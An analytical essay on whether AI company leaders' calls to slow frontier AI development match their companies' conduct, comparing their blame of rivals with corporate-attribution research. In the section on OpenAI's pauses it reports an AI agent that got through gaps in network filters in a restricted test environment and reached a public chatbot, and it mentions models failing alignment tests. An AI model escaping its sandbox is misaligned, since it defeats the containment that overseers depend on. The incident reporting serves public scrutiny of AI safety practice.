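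His statements in January 2026 are harder to reconcile with his position in September. In January he blamed foreign adversaries for his inability to slow down, and called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". He said that AI's faster progress and the Hugging Face incident had changed his mind by September. Both make slowing down more desirable, but he had already told the Davos audience that he would prefer a slower timeline. Neither makes China more willing to slow down or puts America further ahead. If anything, Kimi K3 had made the American lead look shorter.

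In November he addressed the obstacle, arguing that America could restrain China in other ways and had room for reasonable precautions. He could have said most of this in January, when he was already proposing chip controls to gain a few years. But the reversal is smaller than it looks from the quotations. In January he allowed for a slight slowdown protected by chip controls, and in September for a slowdown no longer than the American lead.

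Anthropic's statement in August is more awkward, because Amodei was probably already starting to favor a slowdown when the company made it. On 14 August the company said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Four weeks later Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down, and that he had become convinced of this "over the last few months".

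Anthropic can reply that pacing differs from pausing, since Amodei's proposal lets training continue. New evidence also appeared in between, when METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August. Amodei's essay links to that investigation when describing how the agents behaved.

### Altman from 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that he wanted regulation that "does not slow us down". By the following July he was among the leaders who said they supported pacing, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*. In September he accepted that pacing would have drawbacks, but thought they were worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

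When OpenAI announced its August pause, Altman presented it as keeping an old promise, writing on X that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety. That is partly true, because OpenAI had set a threshold and responded when a model reached it. Most of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

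He explained much less about China. In 2024 and 2025 he had argued that America had to hurry because an authoritarian rival was close behind, and by September 2026 China was closer. In his statements backing pacing, he doesn't explain why America could now accept a delay. Others were still making his old argument. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying, four days before Altman endorsed Amodei's essay, that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

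Altman may now think that losing control of AI would be worse than losing to China. He and Brockman implied this in November, when they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control to it. But in the same essay they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and wrote that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Racing urgently against China could conflict with being willing to give up superintelligence, and they don't say which they would put first.

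### What different listeners heard

The clearest mismatch between what different audiences heard dates from 2017. OpenAI's founders were emailing each other about Google's chips and a possible dictatorship under Hassabis, while Altman was telling American intelligence officials, who might provide billions of dollars, about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". He may have feared both Google and China. The emails became public through a lawsuit about OpenAI's structure, so they might leave out conversations about China.

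Altman's statements in 2026 were more consistent. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that he had told an all-hands meeting about possibly coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival laboratories. Amodei's essay appeared the next day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman, in his public reply, said pacing had been a primary topic inside OpenAI for weeks. The earlier staff meeting supports this, so he wasn't simply echoing a competitor. But he apparently spoke to staff of a "pause" and told the public that progress would stay rapid.

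Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, reported by Axios, was OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory third-party audits in several states, including Massachusetts. That same month, Altman promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access.

A company can support voluntary evaluation and oppose a state law without contradiction, and OpenAI had been asking for a single federal scheme since 2025. But OpenAI also argues that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A mandatory audit helps with this problem because competitors have to submit to it too. If Bores describes the lobbying correctly, OpenAI was opposing part of the solution to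 a problem it describes itself.

Hassabis has given his audiences nearly the same account. He told a Bloomberg journalist, the crowd at Davos and listeners at Stanford that he would like to go slower and that this requires coordination. He objected to the 2023 letter on the grounds that chips would keep improving during a long pause, but he did not mention this problem when he said at Davos that he would support a worldwide pause. He may have had a shorter pause in mind.

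### New obstacles, same conclusion

The leaders and their companies have changed whom or what they blame, but each time they concluded that their own company should keep building. Altman blamed Google in 2015 and China in 2024 and 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI again pointed to competing laboratories. Musk blamed Google, then a single dominant company that was probably OpenAI, and by 2025 he blamed nobody in particular. Amodei blamed foreign adversaries in January 2026, and in a later warning Anthropic pointed to a lack of public deliberation.

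If a leader keeps changing his reason but not his conclusion, he may have a reason he hasn't stated, or his rivals may have changed. Google dominated AI in 2015, when no Chinese laboratory was close, but by 2025 DeepSeek was a serious competitor.

The period after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 can help separate these explanations, because the threat from Google had weakened and the threat from China was still weak. ChatGPT had caught Google off guard, and even in early 2025 Alphabet's president put American models more than a year ahead of China's. If fear of Google or China kept OpenAI from slowing down, this was its best chance to do so.

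OpenAI doesn't seem to have used its lead to slow down. Ethics Unwrapped notes that critics accused it of starting an arms race by deploying products so quickly. Jan Leike, who had led safety work there, said safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In OpenAI's defence, Google responded quickly, so OpenAI may have felt its lead was safe for only a few months, but Google was responding to OpenAI's own product, ChatGPT.

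### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI did slow down in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers did smaller ones to check how the models behaved. New security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also estimated that monitoring its models took roughly 20% as much computing power as running them.

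Anthropic had said four days earlier that it didn't need to pause. So OpenAI held back some of its work even though its closest competitor had publicly declined to do the same. Leaders who say "we can't slow down alone" claim this is impossible.

OpenAI paused training again a month later. On 20 September, an AI agent working on an information-retrieval task in a restricted test environment got through a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it within another three. The company stopped training and evaluating its newest models, abandoned the run involved, and chose to start a new one with more safeguards. ChatGPT continued as normal for customers. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

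OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

The two pauses add up to about 25 days, roughly a seventh of a six-month lead over China. They would therefore fall well within Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down by as much as they are ahead. The true delay could be shorter, because some work continued, or longer, because OpenAI threw away a training run and a nearly finished model.

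A leading company can therefore stop for weeks and still compete. OpenAI's experience doesn't show that a company could stop for a year, which is closer to the pause Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. In 2025 Altman told Senator Cruz that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. That is hard to reconcile with what happened in 2026, when OpenAI held back a release because of its own tests and had another flagship ready within weeks. A government might take much longer to decide, but that would be an objection to slow approval rather than to requiring approval.

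OpenAI mostly stopped because something had gone wrong or a model might be dangerous. This is closer to Zuckerberg's condition, that a company should take its time when it finds a problem, than to the coordinated pacing Altman endorsed.

OpenAI was also quick to start again. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the first pause. On 28 September it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework for that documentation. The second pause ended three days after the paper came out.

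Altman kept his promise about evaluators. In November, about nine weeks after he made it, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce had begun independently assessing its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

### Releases after the September calls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

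Neither release broke a promise, because Amodei had written that "progress will still seem fast" and Altman had said it would remain rapid. Almost any release schedule would have fit what they promised.

OpenAI had planned to release models even faster than it did. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out about ten weeks apart, and the company had planned another release between them but shelved that model after it failed alignment tests. Customers waited a few weeks longer for a better model as a result, a small but real delay during which Anthropic was free to sell its own new model.

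Meta also released models in October, which was consistent with Zuckerberg having declined to endorse a coordinated slowdown. He has never said that he would like to go slower but can't. His record is fairly steady, from his worry in 2025 about being late to his view in 2026 that each company should set its own pace.

### Anthropic's fourteen days

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes further voluntary steps that Amodei announced in his essay of 30 November. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. It also moved its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. It said the time had let it move staff to security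 and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The article adds that Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general releases of new ones.

Amodei said no incident or suspected incident had prompted the pretraining delay, so it differs from OpenAI's pauses and is closer to what a company would do if it really wanted to go slower. Its significance depends on how much it slowed the company down.

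The waiting period is meant to interrupt recursive self-improvement. Amodei recommended that legislation begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic's own wait is only a sixth to a quarter as long.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates how much delay a 14-day wait per generation of Claude might add. He assumes that there are six more generations between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. The waits would then total 84 days. He calls his assumptions optimistic.

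Even 84 days is probably too many, because researchers can go on working with the previous model while they wait. Suppose research runs at speed *u* with the old model and would run at speed *v* with the new one. A 14-day wait then delays progress by

14 × (1 − *u*/*v*) days.

If the old model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it two and a half times as fast, the wait delays research by 2.8 days. Over six models, the delay adds up to about 17 days. These speeds are invented, but they show why the delay is shorter than the wait.

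Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives estimates from a more detailed model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Step | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

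All of these are medians with wide uncertainty. In the model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the January run can use better methods than a November run would have.

Lifland still calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks it is good practice for longer ones. But he wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. The pause is meant partly to show China that the offer is serious. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing.

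Häggström's main objection is that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and others will do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. Whether Amodei is inconsistent depends on which of his claims one tests. If he is in a prisoner's dilemma, he is right to take a small step alone and ask for a law that would require everyone to take a larger one. But if he believes Anthropic leads by example, a longer wait would set a stronger example.

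Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of the race to the top. He says Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can also compete on safety practices, and draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's own practices woefully inadequate. Since Amodei concedes that the race to the top also works for a company that is behind, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could pursue it from second place.

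If Anthropic wanted to lead only for the sake of influence, it should be willing to let a rival pass it when the loss of influence would be small enough. That would be a demanding test of its explanation, and a 14-day limit on one use of a new model falls far short of it. Mowshowitz also grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice.

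### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to its race with OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), he also said that the people building AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

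Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Hubinger's statement doesn't meet this condition, because he said only that a plan was missing, and someone may still find one. So Anthropic can continue for as long as safety seems possible in principle, even if its head of alignment science doubts that it will be achieved in time. A stricter condition would be to stop unless the company had a plan that its alignment researchers believed in, which Anthropic apparently lacked in September.

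OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had expressed a similar doubt two days before Coxon resigned, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier.

Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger but disagree about what to do. In the autumn, a wider debate about this included a proposal to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which would apply to companies and to individual employees. Scott Alexander wrote against it, while Mowshowitz, Häggström and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for it. Coxon had roughly followed the proposal as an employee, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has done so as a company.

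### Words and conduct

| Leader | Party blamed | Stated condition for slowing down | Conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman | Google in 2015; China in 2017, 2024 and 2025; competing laboratories in 2026 | Limits that every frontier developer adopts | OpenAI paused some training twice, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and admitted evaluators. It released flagships in September and November 2026. |
| Amodei | Authoritarian states, mainly China; other companies in general | Chip controls; common limits, preferably in law | Anthropic admitted evaluators, adopted a 14-day wait and delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. It released a flagship in November 2026. |
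| Hassabis | Competition in general; China as a reason that any pause must be worldwide | A worldwide pause or minimum standards | He reportedly resisted some efforts to raise Google's AI revenue. Brin urged the staff to go faster, and Hassabis stopped running the laboratory in August 2026. |
| Zuckerberg | No one directly, though he warned against "most other labs" leading | A safety problem in Meta's own models | Meta delayed its Muse agent by several months and released models in October 2026. |
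| Musk | Google and Hassabis, then probably OpenAI | A pause by all companies in 2023; none stated in 2026 | He launched xAI about four months after signing the pause letter, and endorsed Amodei's essay without committing his company to anything. |

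## Do the statements serve the speakers' interests?

A leader who blames a rival may benefit from saying so, may believe it, and may be right. Any one of these can be true without the others. Suppose a factory owner blames a fire for a year of losses. The excuse is convenient whether or not there was a fire. If there was a fire but the losses began months before it, he may believe the excuse even though it is false.

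Researchers in management and accounting have been checking convenient explanations for forty years, because companies have to explain their results to shareholders.

### How companies explain their results

*Attributions in the Board Room* (Bettman and Weitz, 1983) examined 181 letters to shareholders from American companies in metal mining, aerospace, scientific instruments and telecommunications. The letters covered 1972, a good year for the economy, and 1974, a bad one. For each explanation of a company's results, Bettman and Weitz recorded whether the cause was inside or outside the company, likely to last, and within managers' control. Companies tended to credit good results to lasting causes under their own control, and to blame bad results on temporary outside causes beyond their control. The tendency was stronger in 1974.

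A later study, *The justification of organizational performance* (Staw, MacKechnie and Puffer, 1983), compared 49 extremely successful American companies with 32 extremely unsuccessful ones. It found self-serving explanations in the letters, but no significant difference between the two groups. In both groups, share prices rose more in the following month for companies that gave themselves more credit.

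Taking the blame can also be a strategy. Salancik and Meindl studied 18 companies' letters to shareholders over 18 years. Managers of companies with unstable results claimed responsibility for both good and bad outcomes more often than managers of stable companies did. When they cited outside events, they also announced executive changes. Salancik and Meindl concluded that these managers lacked real control and wanted to appear to have it. So a leader like Zuckerberg, who says his company sets its own pace, may be managing his image as much as one who blames China.

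### Bias or better information?

Managers could follow the usual pattern of crediting themselves for good years and blaming outside events for bad ones without wanting to flatter themselves. They plan for success, so they see a good year as the plan working, and after a bad year they look for whatever disrupted it. They may also know more than outsiders about a cancelled contract or a rise in fuel prices.

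Comparing good and bad years helps separate these readings. A company that does badly in a boom has few outside causes to blame, so a manager who only reports what he knows should blame them less often than in a recession. Bettman and Weitz found that explanations of bad results fitted this pattern, while explanations of good results looked more like self-flattery. Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, repeated their study with 208 annual reports from Singapore and found strong support for the view that managers were simply well informed.

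Evidence from Brazil is less favorable to managers. In *The Justification of Organizational Performance in Annual Report Narratives*, Frinhani Tessarolo, Sanches Pagliarussi and Mattos da Luz (2010) coded the letters of 49 companies for a bad year, 2002, and a good one, 2003. The companies credited 90% of good performance to themselves and blamed outside causes for 83% of bad performance. Those that did badly in the good year still tried to protect their image, even though they had little outside trouble to blame. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small.

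The same comparison applies to AI leaders. A leader who only reports the pressure he feels should blame China more as Chinese companies get closer. Altman did the reverse. He told intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in 2017, long before any Chinese model rivalled the American ones, and backed a slower pace in 2026, when Chinese companies were months behind. But two statements are too few to establish a pattern, and the dangers of AI had become much clearer in between, which may explain the change.

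### Separating honest blame from strategic blame

Gong, Hao and Wang (2024), in *Are performance explanations credible or strategic?*, tried to measure both motives. They used software to count explanations that cited outside causes in a large sample of American annual reports, then predicted how much outside blame each company should offer, given how closely its results depended on its industry and the wider economy. They call the predicted part credible and the rest strategic. For example, an airline whose profits have always followed the price of fuel can credibly blame fuel, but a software company that does so is probably making an excuse.

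Poorly performing companies offered more credible explanations and more strategic ones. Investors reacted more strongly to earnings when managers gave more credible explanations, but this effect was weaker for companies with a history of strategic ones. Strategic explanations didn't significantly change how investors reacted, but the pay of managers who offered more of them depended less on performance.

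*Executives Blaming External Factors and Market Reactions* finds a similar benefit in earnings calls. When executives blamed the economy or their industry, their companies' shares tended to do badly over the following quarters. But the blame also made the executives less likely to lose their jobs over poor performance. Such blame may therefore serve executives better than shareholders.

An AI leader could gain the same kind of protection. If one of his company's models causes a disaster, he can point out that he had long said competitors were forcing the pace.

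### What a study of AI leaders would need

Researchers would need complete records of testimony, interviews, earnings calls and, if they could get them, staff meetings. A handful of famous quotations wouldn't be enough, because journalists tend to quote leaders when they say something striking. Reviewers would have to classify each explanation without knowing who gave it. The researchers would also need to measure pressure from rivals at each date, for example by the gap in months between the best models or a recent loss of customers.

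Researchers could then adapt Gong and colleagues' method. If the model predicted that a leader with a six-month lead would name a rival in 30% of his explanations, and he named one in 70%, they would count the extra 40 percentage points as strategic. However, those points would also include the effects of honest mistakes about rivals and of any pressure the researchers had failed to measure. Musk once advised OpenAI's staff to overestimate their competitors, and a leader who took that advice would look dishonest in this study even if he believed what he said.

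Another difficulty is that a fall in profit is bad news for a company, while speed can be good or bad news depending on the audience. A leader may present it to customers as an achievement and to worried legislators as a regrettable necessity. Researchers could use a simpler test and check whether a leader credits the company's engineers when announcing a model early, but blames a competitor when asked why the company didn't wait. They could start with the annual reports that Alphabet and Meta publish.

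### What the leaders gain

| Gain | Rival the leaders cite | Who else gains | Who bears the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lighter regulation | China | Other American developers | People whom the rules would protect |
| Free use of copyrighted works | China | Other American developers, including startups | Authors and publishers |
| Chip controls | China | Other American developers | Nvidia, Chinese developers and their customers |
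| Help with data centres and power | China | Chip makers, builders and power companies | Taxpayers |
| Investment | Google, in OpenAI's early years | Staff who own shares | Investors, if the company fails |
| Recruits | Google, then careless developers in general | Mostly the company itself | The employers they leave |

Blaming China benefits the whole American industry. If Congress decided that training on copyrighted books was fair use, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all save on licences. A leader whose main aim was to beat another American company would gain little from this, which may be why OpenAI and Google asked the White House for nearly the same things in 2025.

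Chip controls help some American companies much more than others. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American ones, and that nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies objected when they heard that Washington might restrict these models. A cheap Chinese model that customers can run themselves directly threatens a company like Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. So Amodei would gain commercially if chip controls held Chinese developers back, whether or not he is right that China would misuse powerful AI.

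Fear of a rival is a less reliable way to attract investors. Musk used it in 2015 to argue for announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million. But investors want to back the company that will win, and a leader who calls a competitor unstoppable gives them a reason to invest in that competitor.

The statements more clearly help with recruitment. An engineer who thinks Google would misuse AI has a reason besides salary to work for OpenAI. That reason wasn't enough on its own, since OpenAI raised its founding team's pay by $100,000 the day after its launch. The argument can also backfire. Coxon left Anthropic because he had concluded that it, too, was racing irresponsibly.

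Politicians may also have their own reasons to accept the argument about China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, capital spending on AI could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. A president who slows that spending risks slowing the economy, so he may welcome a patriotic reason to let it continue.

A company's lobbying helps show which gains it values, because lobbying costs money and legislators can see what the company asks for. Alex Bores charges that technology companies lobby against what they endorse in public, and the opposition to California's Senate Bill 1047 partly supports him. The bill was an early attempt to set binding safety rules for frontier AI. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it in 2024, the year after Altman endorsed calls for regulation. A company can want regulation and still think a particular bill is badly written, but if it opposes one bill after another,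 it should be able to name one it would accept.

### The national-security case against regulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that America would lose to China without the ban, but it didn't become law.

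Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether deregulation would help win it. The answer depends on whether extra speed produces a lasting lead, whether regulation slows innovation substantially, and whether the lead makes the country safer than the rules would have.

The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, which is the best evidence against the first assumption. If a lead disappears that quickly, a country that gives up safety rules for it has made a bad trade. Someone who wants to race could answer that a shrinking gap makes each month more valuable, but this holds only if the race has a finish line, such as AI that improves itself so fast that nobody can catch up. Otherwise, the country has to go without those safety rules for as long as the race lasts.

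On the second assumption, Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and credits environmental standards with creating the carmakers Tesla and BYD. As Abiri notes, much of the research on this question concerns environmental rules, and it may not apply to AI. A carmaker can sell a cleaner engine it invented to comply with a rule, but an AI company may find no buyer for the result of a safety test. Banks and hospitals, however, might pay more for a model that had passed one.

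The third assumption is hard to defend for dangers that spread. An American model that helps terrorists build a biological weapon threatens Americans even if China has nothing comparable.

Abiri concludes that the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. That may explain why the idea is popular, but it doesn't show that it is wrong. Abiri's case has to rest on the objections to its three assumptions, which would be equally strong if no company profited from deregulation.

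### Would a slowdown lock in the leaders?

Critics make the same charge of self-interest against leaders who want to slow down. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they hindered it. Anthropic had told investors it saw a possible $30 trillion market, and Karpf observes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the company's share sale. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, thinks the front-runners want to turn a short-term lead into a permanent barrier, according to Global Times.

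The cost of compliance is the strongest support for this charge of regulatory capture. Suppose tests and audits cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half of revenue for one that earns $40 million. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex certification process, while startups would struggle.

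Altman, Amodei and Hassabis can reply that they want to regulate only the few models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. A company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford to test it. This argument is weaker for a startup that builds a frontier model cheaply, and for an open-weight developer that earns little from each model.

Whether a slowdown favours the leader also depends on how it works. If Anthropic is six months ahead of a rival and both companies go at half speed, the rival needs twelve months to reach Anthropic's present level, so Anthropic can sell the better product for longer. But if regulators instead cap capability at a level Anthropic has already reached, the rival catches up in six months.

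Amodei wants limits on the rate of progress, which would suit Anthropic for as long as it leads. But he also recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for capabilities research. If the law followed Anthropic's own version, the wait would apply only to models that advance the frontier, so it would mostly affect the leader. OpenAI's November proposal is closer to a ceiling, because its limits rise only when safeguards are ready, and OpenAI would have less to gain from it if it were ahead.

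Trent, a technology blogger, gives an example that supports Karpf's suspicion. In February 2026, he writes, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous models. It said that less careful developers would take the lead if it slowed down alone. Blaming rivals directly benefited Anthropic by releasing it from a promise. If the reason was true, the original promise was unwise, and Anthropic should have known this at the time, since it had competitors then too.

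Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators could stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the people at the next desk, they will eventually apply for those jobs. If they earn the same, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. Anthropic has said it wants evaluators who own none of its shares, which helps with the second problem but not the first. Making evaluators wait before they could join a company they had judged would reduce both the temptation and the appearance of it.

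AI companies may want rules even if they gain no advantage over startups, simply because they prefer a predictable agency to improvised restrictions. According to Axios, the Trump administration intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

### The timing of Amodei's essay

Global Times notes that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Zhang suggests that if revenue growth slowed, Anthropic could present the slower growth as responsible leadership. The newspaper also lists the company's recent commitments to buy computing power, including $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. It argues that a company wanting to slow down wouldn't behave like this.

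Anthropic's chip purchases are weak evidence, because the company needs chips to serve its customers as well as to train new models. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would probably also buy chips, because it would prepare to race until the others agreed to stop.

The timing may count in Amodei's favour. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown, and few executives would choose to frighten the market just before selling shares. At a valuation of $2 trillion, Anthropic would sell 5% of the company to raise $100 billion. If the valuation fell by a tenth, it would have to sell about 5.6% to raise the same amount, and existing owners would be $200 billion poorer on paper. But some investors may have taken the warning as a sign of how powerful Anthropic's models were. The essay also came four days after Coxon's resignation, which would explain its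 timing even without the share sale.

Global Times presents Chinese open models as the alternative to American ones and opposes chip controls, so it has its own reason to doubt any American who supports the controls. That makes its account of motives less reliable, but the figures it reports for Anthropic's contracts are easy to check.

Anthropic pays about $1.25 billion a month, or some $15 billion a year, to SpaceX, which also owns Musk's AI company. Musk therefore earns money from a competitor, and their rivalry is a poor guide to why he wrote "Dario is right".

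### The view from behind

If a leader who is ahead gains from slowing everyone down, one who is behind should want the race to continue. Barmann (2026) makes this charge against Zuckerberg in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, since he rejected Amodei's proposal while Meta was trying to catch up. Barmann also reads Zuckerberg's post as an advertisement for the Muse agent, which Meta had launched the week before.

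The charge is plausible, but Zuckerberg held this view before Meta's difficulties began. In 2016, when Facebook was among the leaders in AI, an interviewer asked him whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical". The next year, Sutskever estimated that Facebook's AI laboratory had at least 25 times as many graphics chips as OpenAI. Zuckerberg's opinion has changed less than his interests have, which suggests that he holds it sincerely.

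Altman made one of his warnings before he had an AI company to promote. In February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. By late 2023, when OpenAI had become far more valuable, he was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. He may have changed his mind, or the warning may have become inconvenient.

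Position in the race doesn't predict the other leaders' views very well. Hassabis and Altman both supported the direction of Amodei's essay, although a speed limit would have made it harder for their companies to catch up. Google was behind Anthropic in coding, and Karpf thought Anthropic was beating OpenAI.

Most technology executives do not find it profitable to warn of disaster. Trent argues that fear helps sell AI, because a product that might end civilization must be very powerful. If this were an obviously good sales technique, Jensen Huang would have good reason to use it, since Nvidia sells chips to nearly all of these companies, but he said in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work.

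### How much words can prove

Interests and old quotations only go so far, because a sincere leader and an insincere one will often say the same thing. Bayes' rule shows how much an observer can learn from a statement or an act:

odds of sincerity afterwards = odds before × (chance that a sincere leader would do it ÷ chance that an insincere leader would do it).

Suppose that 90% of sincere leaders would say "I would slow down if my rivals did", and that 90% of insincere leaders would say it too, because it sounds responsible and requires nothing of them. Since both groups are equally likely to say it, the statement is no evidence of whether a leader is sincere, however often the leader repeats it.

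Now suppose that half of sincere leaders would take some expensive step, such as cancelling a profitable product, but only 10% of insincere ones would, so the ratio is 5. If a leader takes that step, an observer who began at 50% should now think there is about an 83% chance that the leader is sincere, and one who began at 20% should move to about 56%.

A leader who doesn't take the step loses less credibility than he would have gained by taking it. If half of sincere leaders and 90% of insincere ones wouldn't take it, then not taking it multiplies the odds that he is sincere by 5/9. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance he was sincere should lower that to about 36%. This is a reason for suspicion but far from proof of bad faith.

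An act is strong evidence of sincerity only if an insincere leader would be much less likely to do it. A legally required recall of a dangerous product may be expensive, but it is weak evidence because both kinds of leader would carry it out. Several acts are also weaker evidence than they seem if they have a common cause. If a sincere leader is five times as likely as an insincere one to do each of two acts, and the acts are independent, together they favor sincerity by 25 to 1. But a company that wanted a reputation for caution might do both as part of a single publicity campaign.

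Even strong evidence that a leader is sincere does not show that his claims are true. A leader who gives up billions of dollars because he fears China has shown that his fear is real, but he may still be wrong about what China is doing.

### OpenAI's delayed share sale

Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, telling Fortune on 11 September that it would be an ill-advised moment "given everything happening with safety". *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports his explanation that OpenAI must be able to make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest. This reason is sensible, because new shareholders might object to a pause in training that cost them money, and a private company has fewer shareholders to satisfy.

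At first sight, OpenAI's IPO delay looks like a costly signal, an act whose cost would probably deter an insincere speaker. Garfinkle (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that investors had put more than $180 billion into the company and would now wait longer for a return. She thinks the safety fears are valid but wonders whether a future apocalypse is easier to talk about than present concerns.

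But OpenAI had other reasons to wait, most of which came earlier. Fortune (2025) cited an October 2025 report that the company's chief financial officer was already aiming for a 2027 listing. In December Altman said he was "0%" excited about running a public company. OpenAI later aimed for the second half of 2026, but by June it was leaning towards 2027 again, according to The Decoder. Its advisers were worried about unstable markets and about SpaceX, whose shares had fallen after its record share sale. The main reason for the delay appeared to be that Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion, about 37% above the last private one.

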